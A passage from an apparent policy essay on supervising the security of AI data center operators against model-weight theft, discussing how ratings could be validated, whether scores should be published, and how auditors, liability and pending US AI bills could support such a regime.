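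A conventional statistical test would need about 760 facility-years of data in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five facilities in each group, collecting that would take about 150 years. If the rating covered all 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks, split evenly between the two grades, it would still take about 15 years, and the technology would change several times before then. Undetected thefts would leave even less data. Researchers who tested CAMELS against bank failures had about 550 failures to work with.

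Near misses, such as an intruder who gets in but leaves with nothing, would supply more data. If they averaged one a year at each facility rated 2 and three a year at each one rated 3, data from five facilities in each group could reveal the difference in less than two years. But operators would do most of the counting, and those that look hardest would find the most. A near miss may also have different causes from a real disaster. Amateurs who try stolen passwords, for example, reveal little about how a site would cope with a patient foreign intelligence service.

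Test attacks avoid the counting problem because the supervisor knows how many there were. Suppose facilities scored 2 stop 90% of them and facilities scored 3 stop 70%. About 60 tests in each group would be enough to detect the difference, and five facilities per group could provide them in little more than a year at ten tests each per year. The supervisor would need more tests if several exploited the same weakness. Examiners would also have to set the scores without seeing these results, since a score based on a test can't be said to predict it. The results would show only how well a site copes with attackers the supervisor can hire.

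Having two examiners score the same file independently checks their consistency but not their accuracy, since both could give the same wrong score. Ten facilities with four components each would give 40 pairs of scores a year. If the examiners disagreed on 12, the true rate of disagreement could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 44%. That range is wide, but it is far better than having no estimate. A third examiner could settle any disagreement between a 3 and a 4 before limits took effect.

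A supervisor could not show for many years that a rating of 4 predicts theft, so it should base any restriction on the weakness that examiners found. An operator can check a finding such as "Hired intruders copied a test file through the cooling system's network," and an appeal panel can judge it, which makes it much stronger evidence than the rating alone.

### Who should know the score

Thieves could use published scores to choose a target, and a sanctioned buyer could use them to find an operator with a 4 for customer screening. But AI developers need to know whether the building that holds their model weights is safe, and outsiders need some way to judge the supervisor. Complete secrecy might not last anyway, because a listed company may have to tell investors that it can't switch on $440 million worth of rented capacity, and they will guess why.

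The supervisor could tell affected customers at once, in confidence, as bank agencies do when a technology provider gets a 4 or 5. Those customers could then move their most valuable models or demand repairs. The supervisor could publish the score and the reasons later, after a retest showed that the operator had fixed the weakness. Publishing only the number of operators with each grade might not keep individual scores confidential, because with ten operators it might be easy to work out who has the only 4. Delayed publication would still give the operator a reason to care about its reputation, and would let researchers check old scores against later events. The main drawback is that customers choosing a new operator would have to rely on old information.

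### Licenses, auditors and lawsuits

Duties such as admitting inspectors and reporting break-ins on time work well as pass-or-fail license conditions. Security is harder to handle this way. If the required security level were a license condition, the imaginary operator would fail it, and the supervisor would have to either close a site that does most things well or grant a waiver. A supervisor that grants many waivers, each with its own terms, is in effect grading operators without a written scale.

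Outside auditors could supply staff that a new agency would lack. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* discusses the original version of the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan led. It defends licensing private verifiers for AI models instead of paying the government to test them, on the grounds that the right tests don't exist yet. The verifiers would monitor risks continuously and report at least twice a year, and a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block a dangerous release. The argument is weaker for data centers, because companies already sell simulated break-ins and a supervisor could hire them directly.

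The usual weakness of private audits is that the company chooses and pays its auditor. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI (2026) and many other organizations argued that audits of AI models must be mandatory and independent, because voluntary audits cover only what the companies allow. The supervisor could choose each operator's auditor and bill the operator for the audit. The auditor would collect the evidence and the examiner would set the score, so an operator would gain less by befriending either one.

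Liability requires no rating scale or examiners. Making operators pay for the harm that follows a theft would give them a reason to use everything they know about their own weaknesses, including what an inspector would miss. But someone has to discover the theft, connect it to harm that may occur years later in another country, and find a company rich enough to pay. Current proposals also have other aims. An October draft bill covered in Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Liability might encourage the imaginary operator to make repairs earlier, but nobody could sue over the weak route until someone had used it.

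### The bills in Congress

A supervisor would need legal power to enter facilities, read records, run tests and impose limits. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three major bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the bills appears to cover a company merely because it operates a data center.

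| Bill | Main method | Who would test or verify | What an operator rating could borrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and developer liability | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Access to companies and emergency orders |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before a model's release | Independent verification organizations | A license that officials can withhold |
| FRONTIER Act | Outside verification without binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organizations | A system for licensing auditors |

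The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to bank supervision. Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says it would include civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger protections. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's center for AI standards, require companies to set and obey limits on the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Computing power is an obvious input, so CAISI might be able to limit how much a developer uses. That resembles a limit on new capacity, but it would bind the developer, not the facility's operator, so an operator with poor security could rent the same machines to someone else. Emergency orders would be available almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months.

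The FRONTIER Act has changed since July, but the July version shows why facility operators could fall outside it. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, that version applied only to developers that had trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years also needed an annual independent audit. Only those above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, roughly five companies, needed a licensed verifier. A company that only rents out machines doesn't train models, so the Act would not cover it, however large its facilities. If an operator also develops models, as Meta does, the verifier would mainly examine its models rather than its facilities.

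That version did have a serious penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Representative Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). For the imaginary operator with 50,000 idle chips, that fine would still cost less than half as much per day as obeying a limit on new capacity. A fine for ignoring the limit would have to be higher, or the operator might switch the chips on and pay.

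The bill gave less attention to the regulator. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, points out that a single line in the definitions created the office, which had to license verifiers, police their conflicts of interest and decide when to revoke their licenses. To rate operators, the office would also need examiners, intruders hired to test security, and an appeals process.

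A separate bill from July would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down an AI model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). This suspension power would apply to the model rather than the building that runs it, so it wouldn't help a supervisor who wanted to disconnect one building while the same model kept running safely in another.

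The government has already influenced model releases without a licensing law. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners, at the government's request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch. In August, senators asked the administration which legal authorities it intended to use for such restrictions, and whether those authorities would include export controls (Office of Senator Gillibrand, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Officials could put similar informal pressure on an operator to delay a data center. That could be quick, but the operator would have no published standard to meet and perhaps no decision to appeal.

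### The White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI in general) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The accord's commitments are voluntary, so it gives no official the power to enter a data center or limit its growth. It may supply some auditors, since Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

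Reuters named six companies that had agreed to do so: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft, which own three of the five largest sites in Epoch AI's November figures, are not on the list. Anthropic's auditor could ask how well Amazon guards the New Carlisle site, but would presumably need Amazon's permission to test its physical security.

Even willing auditors would need legal protection for some of the most useful tests. Examiners who apply for computing power through a front company use false papers, and hired intruders may break into customers' systems as well as the operator's. A law creating the rating would have to authorize both kinds of test and specify who pays if an intruder accidentally damages a customer's work.
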